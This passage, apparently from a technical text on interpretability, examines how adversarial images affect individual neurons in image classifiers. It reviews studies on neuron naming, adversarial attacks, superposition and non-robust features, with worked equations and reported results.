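Network Dissection includes somewhat weaker activations. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations across Broden's 60,000 images covers about 50,000 positions. The MonoSemanticity score includes every image, although a pair of images that each have half the maximum activation gets only a quarter of the maximum weight. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) calculates the IoU for any chosen range of activations, so a neuron can have one formula for its strongest responses and another for its moderate ones.

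The scores in this section don't test how a neuron responds to inputs outside the dataset. Dong and colleagues' parrot neuron would do well on every score, because its instability appears only when images are altered. Broden's labels would still be correct for the altered images, because a change too small to see leaves every object where it was. An encoder is less dependable, because it is also a neural network and the same change might alter its embedding.

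## What adversarial images do to single neurons

In 2017, Dong and colleagues built a second version of the ImageNet validation set entirely from adversarial images. They compared the images that most activated each neuron in the two sets, looking for neurons that fire for the wrong thing only when someone has altered the image.

They considered two explanations for why networks mislabel adversarial images. The neurons might still respond to the right objects and parts, but too weakly or too vaguely to produce the right label. In that case "bird head" would remain a fair name for neuron 147 in VGG-16. Alternatively, the neurons might no longer respond to the objects in the image at all.

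### Half a million altered photographs

The attack had to fool AlexNet, VGG-16 and an 18-layer ResNet with the same image. For a photograph $x$ and a target label $y^*$, it searches for the altered image $x^*$ that minimises

$$\lambda\, d(x, x^*) + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \ell_i(x^*, y^*)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two images, $\ell_i$ is the loss of network $i$ on the target label, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the distance and the losses. The sum is small only if all three networks assign the target label. Dong and colleagues attacked the networks together because an image that fools several networks depends less on the peculiarities of any one and is more likely to fool others.

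Each of the 50,000 validation images had ten target classes, the ones to which the networks gave the lowest average probability, for a total of 500,000 adversarial images. The targets had to be unlikely because many ordinary mistakes are reasonable and so reveal little about the neurons. If a network labels a tabby cat "tiger cat", its neurons may still be working well, but that is less plausible if it labels the cat "school bus".

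The attack almost always succeeded. VGG-16 labelled 68.2% of the real images correctly but only 0.32% of the adversarial ones. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 0.32% and ResNet's from 66.4% to 0.02%. But some trace of the original content survived, since the true class was still among ResNet's five most probable labels for about a fifth of the adversarial images.

### The bird-head neuron

For each neuron, Dong and colleagues took the 1% of images in each set that activated it most, which is 500 real images and 5,000 adversarial ones, and used discrepancy maps to mark the regions responsible. The top real images for neuron 147 show bird heads, while its top adversarial images show various objects, most of which VGG-16 mislabelled as birds. The neuron did not fire for adversarial images made from photographs of birds, which the network labelled as something else, but only its responses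 to objects other than birds count as ambiguity.

Other neurons in the same layer behaved similarly, and so did neurons in AlexNet and ResNet. Dong and colleagues concluded that these neurons respond to patches that help to predict certain classes, rather than detecting objects or parts. In their view, those patches happen to show the object in ordinary photographs.

### True content and target class

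To go beyond examples, Dong and colleagues compared three lists of class shares for each neuron:

- $p$ holds the true classes of its top real images.
- $q$ holds the true classes of its top adversarial images, meaning what they actually show.
- $\tilde q$ holds the target classes of the same adversarial images, meaning what the attack made the networks call them.

With $A$ as the table of class similarities from the consistency score, the two comparisons are

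$$\mathrm{CS}_1 = \frac{p^T A\, q}{\sqrt{p^T A\, p}\,\sqrt{q^T A\, q}}, \qquad \mathrm{CS}_2 = \frac{p^T A\, \tilde q}{\sqrt{p^T A\, p}\,\sqrt{\tilde q^T A\, \tilde q}}$$

Both are cosine similarities, so a value of 1 means the two lists match. CS1 is high if the neuron responds to the same content in both sets, and CS2 is high if it follows the target label.

Suppose all of a neuron's top real images show birds, while 80% of its top adversarial images are teapots altered to pass as birds and the other 20% are birds altered to pass as teapots. If the two classes are unrelated, CS1 is 0.24 and CS2 is 0.97.

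Across the convolutional layers of each network, neurons with higher consistency scores on real images had lower CS1 and higher CS2. Therefore, the neurons that look most like object detectors in ordinary photographs followed the target label most closely.

The fall in CS1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because CS1 would fall as a neuron's score rises even if the attack simply scrambled every neuron's responses. If a neuron's top images were a random sample of each set, $p$ and $q$ would both be spread over hundreds of classes, and CS1 would be about 0.5 even without counting related classes. If the top real images came from only ten classes and the adversarial ones were still random, CS1 would be about 0.09. Scrambling should make CS2 fall in the same way, but CS2 rose, so the attack must have pushed the high-scoring neurons towards the target class in particular.

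### Whole layers

Dong and colleagues also measured how far an adversarial image moves in the space of a whole layer. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations of the last convolutional layer for image $x$, let $R_y$ be the activations for all real validation images of class $y$, and let $\bar d$ be the average distance between points. For an adversarial image $x^*$ with true class $y$ and target class $y^*$,

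$$r_1 = \frac{\bar d(\phi(x^*), R_y)}{\bar d(R_y, R_y)}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{\bar d(\phi(x^*), R_{y^*})}{\bar d(R_y, R_{y^*})}$$

Unaltered photographs would average about 1 on both ratios. The average $r_1$ was 1.07 for AlexNet, 1.26 for VGG-16 and 1.34 for ResNet, and the average $r_2$ was 0.80, 0.73 and 0.76. In VGG-16, an adversarial image is on average 26% farther from real images of its own class than those images are from one another. It is also 27% closer to the target class than those images usually are. A general weakening of the activations cannot explain this, because it would tend to reduce both ratios.

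The ratios have different denominators, so they don't show whether the image ends up closer to the target class than to its own. In VGG-16, it would do so only if the distance between the two classes were less than about 1.7 times the distance between images within one class. That seems likely, because photographs of the same thing vary a lot, but Dong and colleagues don't report the distances.

The adversarial images are also atypical of the target class. Dong and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the activations of real training images in each class, then measured how well each image matched the distribution for its predicted label. This measure distinguished adversarial from real images with an AUROC of 0.82 for AlexNet, 0.85 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet.

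### The 2019 measurements

In 2019, Dong and colleagues calculated the consistency score separately on real images and on adversarial images made with untargeted FGSM. They also repeated Network Dissection on an adversarial version of Broden, made with an iterated attack that targets the least likely class. The table gives the results for normally trained networks, along with the 2017 distance ratios.

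| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$, distance from own class | 1.07 | 1.26 | 1.34 |
| $r_2$, distance from target class | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Mean consistency score, real images | 0.0162 | 0.0296 | 0.0261 |
| Mean consistency score, adversarial images | 0.0116 | 0.0187 | 0.0133 |
| Neurons matching an object, real images | 17.2% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Neurons matching an object, adversarial images | 10.2% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
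| Neurons matching any concept, real images | 38.7% | 62.4% | 57.5% |
| Neurons matching any concept, adversarial images | 28.6% | 13.0% | 12.2% |

Adversarial images raise the effective number of unrelated classes for the average VGG-16 neuron from about 34 to 53, and for the average ResNet neuron from 38 to 75. They also reduce the number of VGG-16 neurons that match an object by more than four fifths. The number falls from 177 to 33 if these neurons are the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer, as the percentages suggest.

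A neuron can lose its match without responding to another concept, because it may fire in scattered places that don't overlap any labelled region enough to pass the cut-off. The fall in the consistency score is closer to what Dong and colleagues mean by ambiguity, since it shows that the images activating a neuron come from a wider range of classes.

### What a successful attack has to change

VGG-16 computes its label from the activations in its last pooling layer, so an attack can't change the label without changing some of those activations. When an attack makes the network label a teapot as a "bird", we should expect higher activations in some of the neurons that count as evidence for birds.

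This also affects how to read the trend in CS2. Dong and colleagues pooled neurons from all convolutional layers, and the neurons with high consistency scores are probably concentrated in the late ones. Late layers are closer to the output, where the target class has to show up, so the trend may partly reflect a neuron's depth. Comparing neurons within a single layer would separate the effect of depth from that of consistency.

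How much an attack changes a neuron's responses depends on the network as well as on the attack's success. AlexNet mislabels adversarial images as reliably as VGG-16 does, but its $r_1$ is only 1.07 and about three quarters of its concept matches survive. Both networks have three fully connected layers after the last convolutional one, and in AlexNet those layers seem to turn a smaller disturbance into a wrong label. ResNet has only one such layer, so nearly the whole change has to be present in its last convolutional layer.

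*Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) compared which units were active for an original image and for a version altered to change the label. The network was CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. In the fifth convolutional layer, 70% of the units active for either image were active for both. In the second fully connected layer, the overlap was 39%. These figures don't show how much the activations of the shared units changed.

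Their main experiment was a different attack, which ignores the label and tries to copy the inside of the network. It takes a source image $I_s$ and an unrelated guide image $I_g$, and searches for an image $I$ that solves

$$\min_I \|\phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta,$$

where $\phi_k$ gives the activations of layer $k$. The constraint keeps every pixel value within $\delta$ of the source, usually 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The result might look like a photograph of a car to a person while producing nearly the same activations as a photograph of a dog.

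In the second fully connected layer, this attack reduced the distance to the guide to about 12% of its original value. In a test with 100 random pairs, CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's. The altered images and their sources shared only 12% of active units. On two statistical tests, the altered images also looked typical of the region around the guide, unlike images altered only to change the label. Dong and colleagues' detector would probably do worse against this attack because it relies on adversarial images being outliers.

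*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports a related result. Altering one image in a random pair could make a standard network represent both similarly, though they still looked completely different.

These results support Dong and colleagues' second explanation more strongly than their own attack does. If almost any image can produce almost any other image's activations, then no neuron in that layer has a concept label that holds for all images. But Sabour and colleagues got similar results in networks with random weights, where no neuron had learned to detect anything. With one kind of random weights, the distance to the guide also fell to 12%. Because this kind of attack also works on untrained networks, it cannot measure how well a neuron has learned its concept.

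### Ranks and activations

Comparing top images can also mislead because every neuron has a top 1% in every set, however weakly it responds. If neuron 147 had an activation of 90 for bird heads and never more than 10 for adversarial images, its top adversarial images would still be a mix of unrelated objects, even though it responded only weakly to them. Dong and colleagues describe the adversarial images as highly activating, but they don't report the activations.

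Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, measured activations directly. They attacked one neuron at a time in the last layer before the output of a 50-layer ResNet, looking for the small change to an image that moves the neuron's response the most. To compare neurons with different ranges, they divided the result by the spread of each neuron's responses to ordinary images:

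$$\tilde s_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} |r_i(x) - r_i(x + \delta)|\Big]$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the response of neuron $i$ to image $x$, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary images, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. In a normally trained network, the response changed by more than ten standard deviations on average. Activations in this layer cannot go below zero, so changes this large must mostly be increases, which would take a neuron far above its usual response to ordinary images.

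This answers the objection about ranking for attacks on a chosen neuron, but not fully for the 2017 experiment, where the attack targeted the label and could spread its effect over many neurons. Settling the question would require counting how many adversarial images activate a neuron above the threshold that defines its top 1% of real images.

### Changing a neuron's name

An image that makes a classifier give the wrong label must change activations in late layers. Attacking a neuron directly also avoids this problem. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) used such attacks to change the names that automatic methods give to neurons. They altered some of the images used to choose the names, without changing the network.

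An attacker can try to change a neuron's name from "bus" to "bed" by altering some of the images used to name it. In each altered image, the attack lowers the neuron's average activation on pixels that show buses and raises it on pixels that show beds. PGD finds the change, which may not exceed $\epsilon$ at any pixel. Srivastava and colleagues tried this on neuron 191 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes. They altered 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images, or 4%. With changes of at most 2/255, the neuron's IoU with "bus" fell to 0.10. With changes of at most 3/255, Network Dissection named it "bed", with an IoU of 0.17. This is four times the cut-off for a detector, so the new name would not look suspicious.

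Changes of up to 6/255 to fewer than a tenth of the images were enough to give 57% of the tested neurons in the last convolutional layer a name chosen in advance, compared with about 5% in an early layer. Changing a neuron's name to any other name was much easier. With a limit of 4/255, this worked for 96% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer and 52% in the early one. But if a neuron's IoU with "bus" is barely higher than with "car", a slight disturbance can swap the two names, so the attacks with a chosen name are better evidence that a neuron's responses have really changed.

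When the attack could change a neuron's name to any other name, it changed every object, part, scene and material name in the last layers. Texture and colour names stayed the same more often. The 2019 results show a similar pattern. In ResNet-18, the share of neurons matching a texture fell by about two thirds on adversarial images, while the share matching an object fell by more than four fifths.

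Srivastava and colleagues add that their changes are hard to notice because they reduce the network's accuracy by less than 2%. This small drop doesn't show that the network still labels the altered images correctly. In the example for the second naming method they tested, they altered 800 of 36,500 images, so mislabelling every one of them would have lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

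The pattern that excites a neuron may also be less strange than the top adversarial images suggest. *NAT* (2025) trained a separate image-altering network against each of 512 neurons in VGG-16. When nothing limited the size of the change, the patterns these networks added resembled the image that feature visualization produces for the attacked neuron, though so far this comparison has only been made by eye. If small changes contain a faint version of the same pattern, a neuron could be responding to its usual pattern in an image where people can't see it. The neuron's name would still be misleading for such an image, but calling its response "unrelated" to its concept would be too strong.

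### Vision transformers

The 2017 networks are old, so it matters whether newer ones behave the same way. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, studied a 12-layer vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Their attack, which resembles that of Sabour and colleagues, alters an image until the network's summary of it closely matches that of an image from another class.

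For 500 pairs of original and altered images, they ranked neurons by importance, calculated as a neuron's activation times its gradient. They then measured what share of the most important neurons for the altered image were not among the most important for the original. This share was small in the first three layers, reached 30 to 40% in the middle layers, and peaked at 60 to 70% in the late layers before falling sharply at the end. These last figures are for the top 2% of neurons. The disturbance starts early and grows with depth, which fits what Sabour and colleagues found in CaffeNet.

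However, it is hard to say what the figures mean for neuron names. A neuron can enter the list because its gradient changed, even if its activation stayed the same. Islam and colleagues also don't report how much the lists differ when random noise is added to an image, or between two ordinary photographs, so a share of 60% has no baseline.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a preliminary test on the directions that sparse autoencoders learn, which tend to have clearer meanings than neurons (*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*). Their autoencoders had 49,152 directions for the 768 activations in a layer of CLIP. They collected 10,000 images that CLIP labelled correctly, each with an altered version that it mislabelled. They then replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the rest of the network run as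 usual.

This restored the correct labels for only 1 to 2% of the altered images in layers 2, 5 and 8, and for 11% in layer 11. Accuracy on the original images stayed at 99% in layers 2, 5 and 8 and fell to 86% in layer 11. The altered images must therefore activate the learned directions differently, in a way that is enough to produce the wrong label even without the details that the autoencoder discards. Replacing mixed neurons with cleaner units does not seem to remove the instability, although Stevinson and colleagues call these results exploratory and don't report which concepts the affected directions stood for.

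### How far a name should reach

Even if attacks make neurons fire for the wrong things, this may not matter for ordinary photographs. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) notes that the noise in adversarial images is very unlikely to occur naturally. Someone has to search for it using the network's gradients. A person who labels a VGG-16 neuron "bird head" to describe how the network handles holiday photographs may never meet an image on which the label fails in this way.

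Srivastava and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, to every image. Network Dissection then changed the names of about 6% of neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which suggests that most names withstand random noise. MILAN, which uses a neural network to write descriptions, changed its descriptions of about 29%. That figure probably overstates the effect on the neurons, because the noise can indirectly affect the network that writes the descriptions, and even a change from "plants" to "green grass" counts.

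Dong and colleagues can reply that a detector's name is a claim about all inputs. Calling neuron 147 a bird-head detector means that it fires because the image contains a bird's head. If it also fires for a teapot image with invisible changes, then something other than a bird's head is enough to make it fire, and that was true before anyone altered the image. The reply is most convincing when people use neuron names to explain mistakes. Someone asking why the network classified a teapot as a bird will find the bird-head neuron active, and may infer from its name that the network detected a bird's head.

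But this standard may be too strict for any neuron, including those in a brain. Guo and colleagues also recorded from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many cells respond most strongly to particular categories, such as faces or hands. They trained a model to predict the responses at 21 recording sites and used it to design altered images. Over six days, they showed these images to the monkey and used the results to improve the model. Each site responded about a tenth as strongly to the attacks as neurons in a normally trained ResNet did. Since the model was imperfect, a better attack might have had a larger effect.

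At 17 of the sites, Guo and colleagues took images from the category that excited the site least and altered them to increase its response. On average, a change of size 4.0 was enough to match the response to the site's preferred category. For comparison, turning a single black pixel white is a change of size 1.73. With a change of size 10, the sites fired at 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred category, and most of the altered images still didn't look like that category. They take this as a reason to doubt that "object detector" is a good description of these cells.

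If we accept that conclusion for both brains and networks, failing under attack no longer separates bad detectors from good ones. The useful comparison is then how large a change to the image it takes to make each one fail. By that measure, the monkey's cells are much better detectors than the neurons of a normally trained ResNet. "Bird head" can accurately describe the ImageNet photographs that neuron 147 responds to most strongly without being much help in explaining why VGG-16 mislabels an adversarial one.

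## Why a small change can make a neuron fire for the wrong thing

An invisible change to a photograph of a teapot can make the bird-head neuron in VGG-16 fire, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is interference: if a layer stores features in overlapping directions, small increases in hundreds of unrelated features can add up to a strong response in the bird-head neuron. The other explanation is that the altered photograph contains a pattern, invisible to people, that is typical of birds. The neuron is ambiguous if interference is the cause, but if the cause is a hidden pattern, the neuron may respond consistently to one thing and only be misnamed.

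### How small overlaps add up

Suppose an image contains features in amounts $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_m$, and a layer stores each feature $i$ along a direction $w_i$ of length 1. Feature 0 is a bird head, and a neuron in the next layer reads it along $w_0$, as in the earlier example with a cat, a car and a dog. If $w_0$ has the same overlap $\delta$ with each of the other $m$ directions, the neuron's reading is

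$$x_0 + \delta\,(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_m).$$

An ordinary photograph contains only a few of the features, so the second term is small. The network can filter it out with a negative bias, a constant that lowers the reading before the ReLU step.

An attacker who changes the features by $r_0, r_1, \dots, r_m$ shifts the reading by $r_0 + \delta(r_1 + \dots + r_m)$. To compare attacks of equal size, let the squares of these changes add up to 1. The shift is the dot product of the list of changes with the list $(1, \delta, \dots, \delta)$. It is largest when the two lists are proportional, and then it equals the length of the second list:

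$$\text{maximum shift} = \sqrt{1 + m\,\delta^2}$$

With 800 interfering features and an overlap of 0.1, the maximum shift is $\sqrt{1 + 8} = 3$. Without overlap, the maximum is 1, which the attacker can reach only by putting the whole change into the bird-head feature.

Most of the shift of 3 comes from features unrelated to birds. The best attack raises the bird-head feature by 0.33, which contributes 0.33 to the shift. It also raises each of the other 800 features by 0.033, which contributes about 0.003 per feature and 2.67 in total. The shift can reach 2.83 even if the attacker doesn't change the bird-head feature. A random change of the same size typically shifts the reading by only about 0.1, because most of the contributions cancel out.

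The effect grows as the layer represents more features per dimension. The Welch bound, a standard result, implies that if $n$ features share $d$ dimensions, the squared maximum shift averages at least $n/d$ over all the features. With nine features per dimension, the root-mean-square maximum shift is therefore at least 3, however the features are arranged.

This calculation overstates the attacker's freedom, because it assumes the attacker can change each feature separately. An attacker can only change pixels, and there may be no small change to the pixels that raises exactly the right 800 features. On the other hand, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that the effect can build up over several layers, because unwanted activations in one layer are inputs to the next, where they can interfere again.

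If this is what happens to the bird-head neuron, it responds to hundreds of unrelated features, each too weakly to show up in its top images. Its instability under attack would then reflect this mixture of responses, which ordinary photographs rarely reveal.

### Vulnerability in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues looked for this effect in their toy networks, which compress and reconstruct artificial features. Without superposition, the weights from the input features to the reconstructed first feature are $(1, 0, 0, 0, \dots)$. With superposition, they look more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \dots)$, and an attacker can exploit every $\epsilon$. More training data wouldn't necessarily remove the $\epsilon$ entries, because superposition can still be the best way for a small network to represent many rare features.

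Elhage and colleagues limited the attacks to a tenth of the average input's size. For very sparse inputs, the ReLU outputs were zero about 99% of the time, so gradients were of little use for finding attacks. They instead calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights, as in the derivation above, and kept the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

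Two of Gorton and Lewis's four lines of evidence also come from toy networks. In one experiment, they trained 30 networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature was present. They then attacked the networks with a little random noise and one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features as pairs of opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip.

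Changing how often features appear also changes the inputs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. In the other toy experiment, Gorton and Lewis avoided this problem by training the same kind of network on equal parts ordinary and attacked inputs, without changing how often features appeared. The networks became less vulnerable to attack and stored fewer features per dimension. In an example they examined closely, the average interference between features was about half that in the normally trained network.

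The trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter too. Elhage and colleagues had also briefly tried adversarial training. It reduced superposition, but they could remove superposition completely only with attacks 80% as large as the inputs, which is far too large to count as a small change.

### Predicting an attack from the weights

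Stevinson and colleagues built an artificial classification task because a toy network that reconstructs features has nothing that corresponds to a wrong label. Each input lists several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network has to pass this information through fewer dimensions than there are classes. The researchers could recalculate the correct label after an attack and count the attack as successful only if it changed the network's label but not the correct one.

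For a linear network, they derived the change $\delta$ to the input that does most to raise class $k$ above class $j$:

$$\delta \propto W_e^{T}(w_k - w_j)$$

Here $W_e$ contains the weights from the input to the narrow layer, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. In the trained networks, evidence for each class enters the narrow layer along roughly the direction the network uses to read that class. The best attack therefore also changes the evidence for other classes, in proportion to how much their directions overlap with $w_k - w_j$.

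One of their examples has three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 has the direction $(1, 0)$ and class 2 has $(0, 1)$. If class 3 has the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$, its overlap with $w_2 - w_1$ is zero, so an attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 has the direction $(0.71, -0.71)$, the overlap is −1.41, and the attack greatly reduces that evidence. Anyone who knows the weights can predict the attack, even though it looks arbitrary in the input.

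The attacks that PGD found matched the formula closely. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random directions. Shi and colleagues caution that the formula doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability. The formula applies to any linear network of this form, with or without overlapping directions, and PGD should find attacks close to it because PGD follows the gradient.

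The controls are better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With five dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for 20. Extra classes may make the task harder, but they don't fully explain the drop, because accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and only 11.1% with eight classes in two.

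Stevinson and colleagues also used the formula to explain why an attack on one network often fools another. If two networks arrange their directions in the same way, apart from a rotation of the whole layer, the best attack is the same for both. When the pieces of evidence were independent, each network learned its own arrangement, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence for certain classes tended to appear together in a fixed circular order, the networks learned almost identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

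### Attacks on vision transformers

To test the account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained 12-layer vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and three other image collections, with a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they measured how much the pixel changes raised or lowered each class's score. They compared these shifts with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the attack's original and target classes because any successful attack has to change those scores.

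On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. In one example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

This pattern can also appear without a narrow layer. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, had a similar effect in transformers with 384 dimensions. As the penalty increased, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

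Some correlation is expected in a very narrow layer. If ten scores depend on the same two numbers, a change that moves one score has to move most of the others too, by amounts that depend on the overlaps. The experiment shows that the side effects of an attack correlate with the overlaps, but not that the overlaps allow the attack to succeed.

Shi and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 transformers' accuracy under attack stayed low and changed little as the layer narrowed. If crowding in this layer were the main weakness, a wider layer should have improved accuracy. Interference in earlier layers might explain why it didn't, but Stevinson and colleagues measured overlaps only between the classes at the output. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but don't claim that it is necessary.

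### Estimating superposition in ResNet-18

Gorton and Lewis also tested ResNet-18, which Dong and colleagues used, by comparing versions trained on ImageNet, one normally and the others to resist attacks of different sizes. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so as a proxy for superposition they trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the network's four stages and measured the reconstruction error. If a layer has more features in superposition, an autoencoder that can use only a fixed number of directions at a time should reconstruct it less accurately.

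The autoencoder's error was consistently lower for the more robust networks, whether it could use 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time. Gorton and Lewis conclude that adversarial training also reduces superposition in real networks, as they could think of nothing else that would lower the error. It is also somewhat unclear which network they analysed. They list the four stages as having 256 to 2,048 channels, which matches a 50-layer ResNet, but the last stage of an 18-layer ResNet has 512.

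The error might also be lower because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore features that an attacker can easily change. The layer would then have less to represent, so the error would fall even if interference had never caused the vulnerability. Shi and colleagues also note that nobody has tested what else might affect this proxy.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder directions were active. In the last stage, the average was 126 for ordinary images and 351 for images altered with PGD. If the attack works through interference, the count should rise, because the attack has to activate many features slightly. But FGSM raised the count only to 128. And if the autoencoder learned from ordinary images, it might need more directions for any unfamiliar activations, even without interference.

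Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different proxy and got a different result. They calculated each autoencoder direction's share $p_i$ of the total activation and converted the shares into an effective number of features,

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

$F$ is smaller when the shares are uneven, as is the effective number of classes that a consistency score is based on. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition.

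After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the effective number of features in an 18-layer ResNet fell by up to half in the early layers but rose up to fourfold in the late ones. In smaller networks, it tended to rise for easy tasks and fall for hard ones, and was more likely to rise in wider networks. These networks became more robust, so robustness doesn't always require less superposition. Gorton and Lewis's result could still be right for ImageNet, a much harder task than CIFAR-10. Both results use proxies that depend on how well an autoencoder recovers a network's features, and these proxies may not measure the same thing.

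Gorton and Lewis's remaining line of evidence is theoretical. They argue that superposition accounts for six known facts about adversarial images:

- Adversarial images exist for almost every network, because almost every network has overlapping features.
- The changes look like noise, because they combine many unrelated features.
- Attacks transfer between networks, presumably because the networks arrange their features in similar ways.
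- Adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the network gives up some of its capacity.
- Robust networks are easier to interpret, because more of their neurons can represent one feature each.
- A network can learn to classify ordinary images from adversarial images with wrong labels, because the changes contain faint combinations of useful features.

All six facts were known before Gorton and Lewis wrote, so explaining them is weaker support than predicting something new would be. They present superposition as a major factor, possibly the main one, but acknowledge that there may be others. Shi and colleagues conclude more narrowly that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is unresolved how common this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

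### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data instead. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

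It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary images, but a small change to the image can remove or reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps predict the label, robust or not.

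Ilyas and colleagues analyse a mathematical version with two normally distributed classes. As a simple case, suppose two independent measurements distinguish birds from teapots. Shape averages +1 for birds and −1 for teapots, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint texture averages +0.1 for birds and −0.1 for teapots, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sign of the shape measurement gives the right label 84% of the time, and the sign of the texture measurement does so 98% of the time.

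The best classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, so shape has a weight of 1 and texture a weight of 40. An average bird scores $1 + 40 \times 0.1 = 5$, and the classifier labels anything above zero a bird. If an attacker lowers the texture measurement by 0.2, the score becomes $1 + 40 \times (-0.1) = -3$, and the classifier labels the bird a teapot. This change is a tenth of the difference in shape between an average bird and an average teapot. The error doesn't come from superposition, since the classifier has two numbers to represent two features.

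A neuron that responded only to this texture would be consistent, firing both for photographs of birds, which have the texture, and for a photograph of a teapot to which an attacker had added it. Someone who looked at the neuron's top images would notice the birds but not the texture, and might name the neuron "bird head". The altered teapot would look like a false alarm only because of that name.

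Whether such a neuron is ambiguous depends on how we define a concept. If a concept must be something people can name in an image, the neuron is ambiguous, because it fires for birds and teapots, which are unrelated. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The texture could be a single feature under that definition. Dong and colleagues come close to this second view when they conclude that these neurons respond to patches that help predict certain classes.

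There may be no better name, though. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. People understand the name "bird head", but it is wrong, and an accurate description of the texture might mean nothing to them.

### Learning from photographs with the wrong labels

The argument that only the name is wrong requires the hidden pattern to exist in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows:

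1. Take each training image in CIFAR-10 and choose a target class at random.
2. Change the image slightly, so that a normally trained network assigns it to the target class.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these images and labels, then test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "ship" for no visible reason. Yet a network trained on it labelled 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. On Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for training on the original data.

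In a stricter version, the target depended on the original class, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would call dogs cats and do badly on ordinary images. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet, so the changes must contain something that also helps identify the target classes in ordinary photographs.

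The same idea offers another explanation of why attacks transfer. Networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features, so a change to those features should fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the stricter dataset. Attacks designed for the original network most often fooled the types that learned most from this dataset.

Faint traces of visible features might have leaked into the changes. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that these robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random targets. This weakens that result but doesn't explain most of it. Leakage is a less likely explanation for the stricter version, in which the visible features mostly point to the wrong class.

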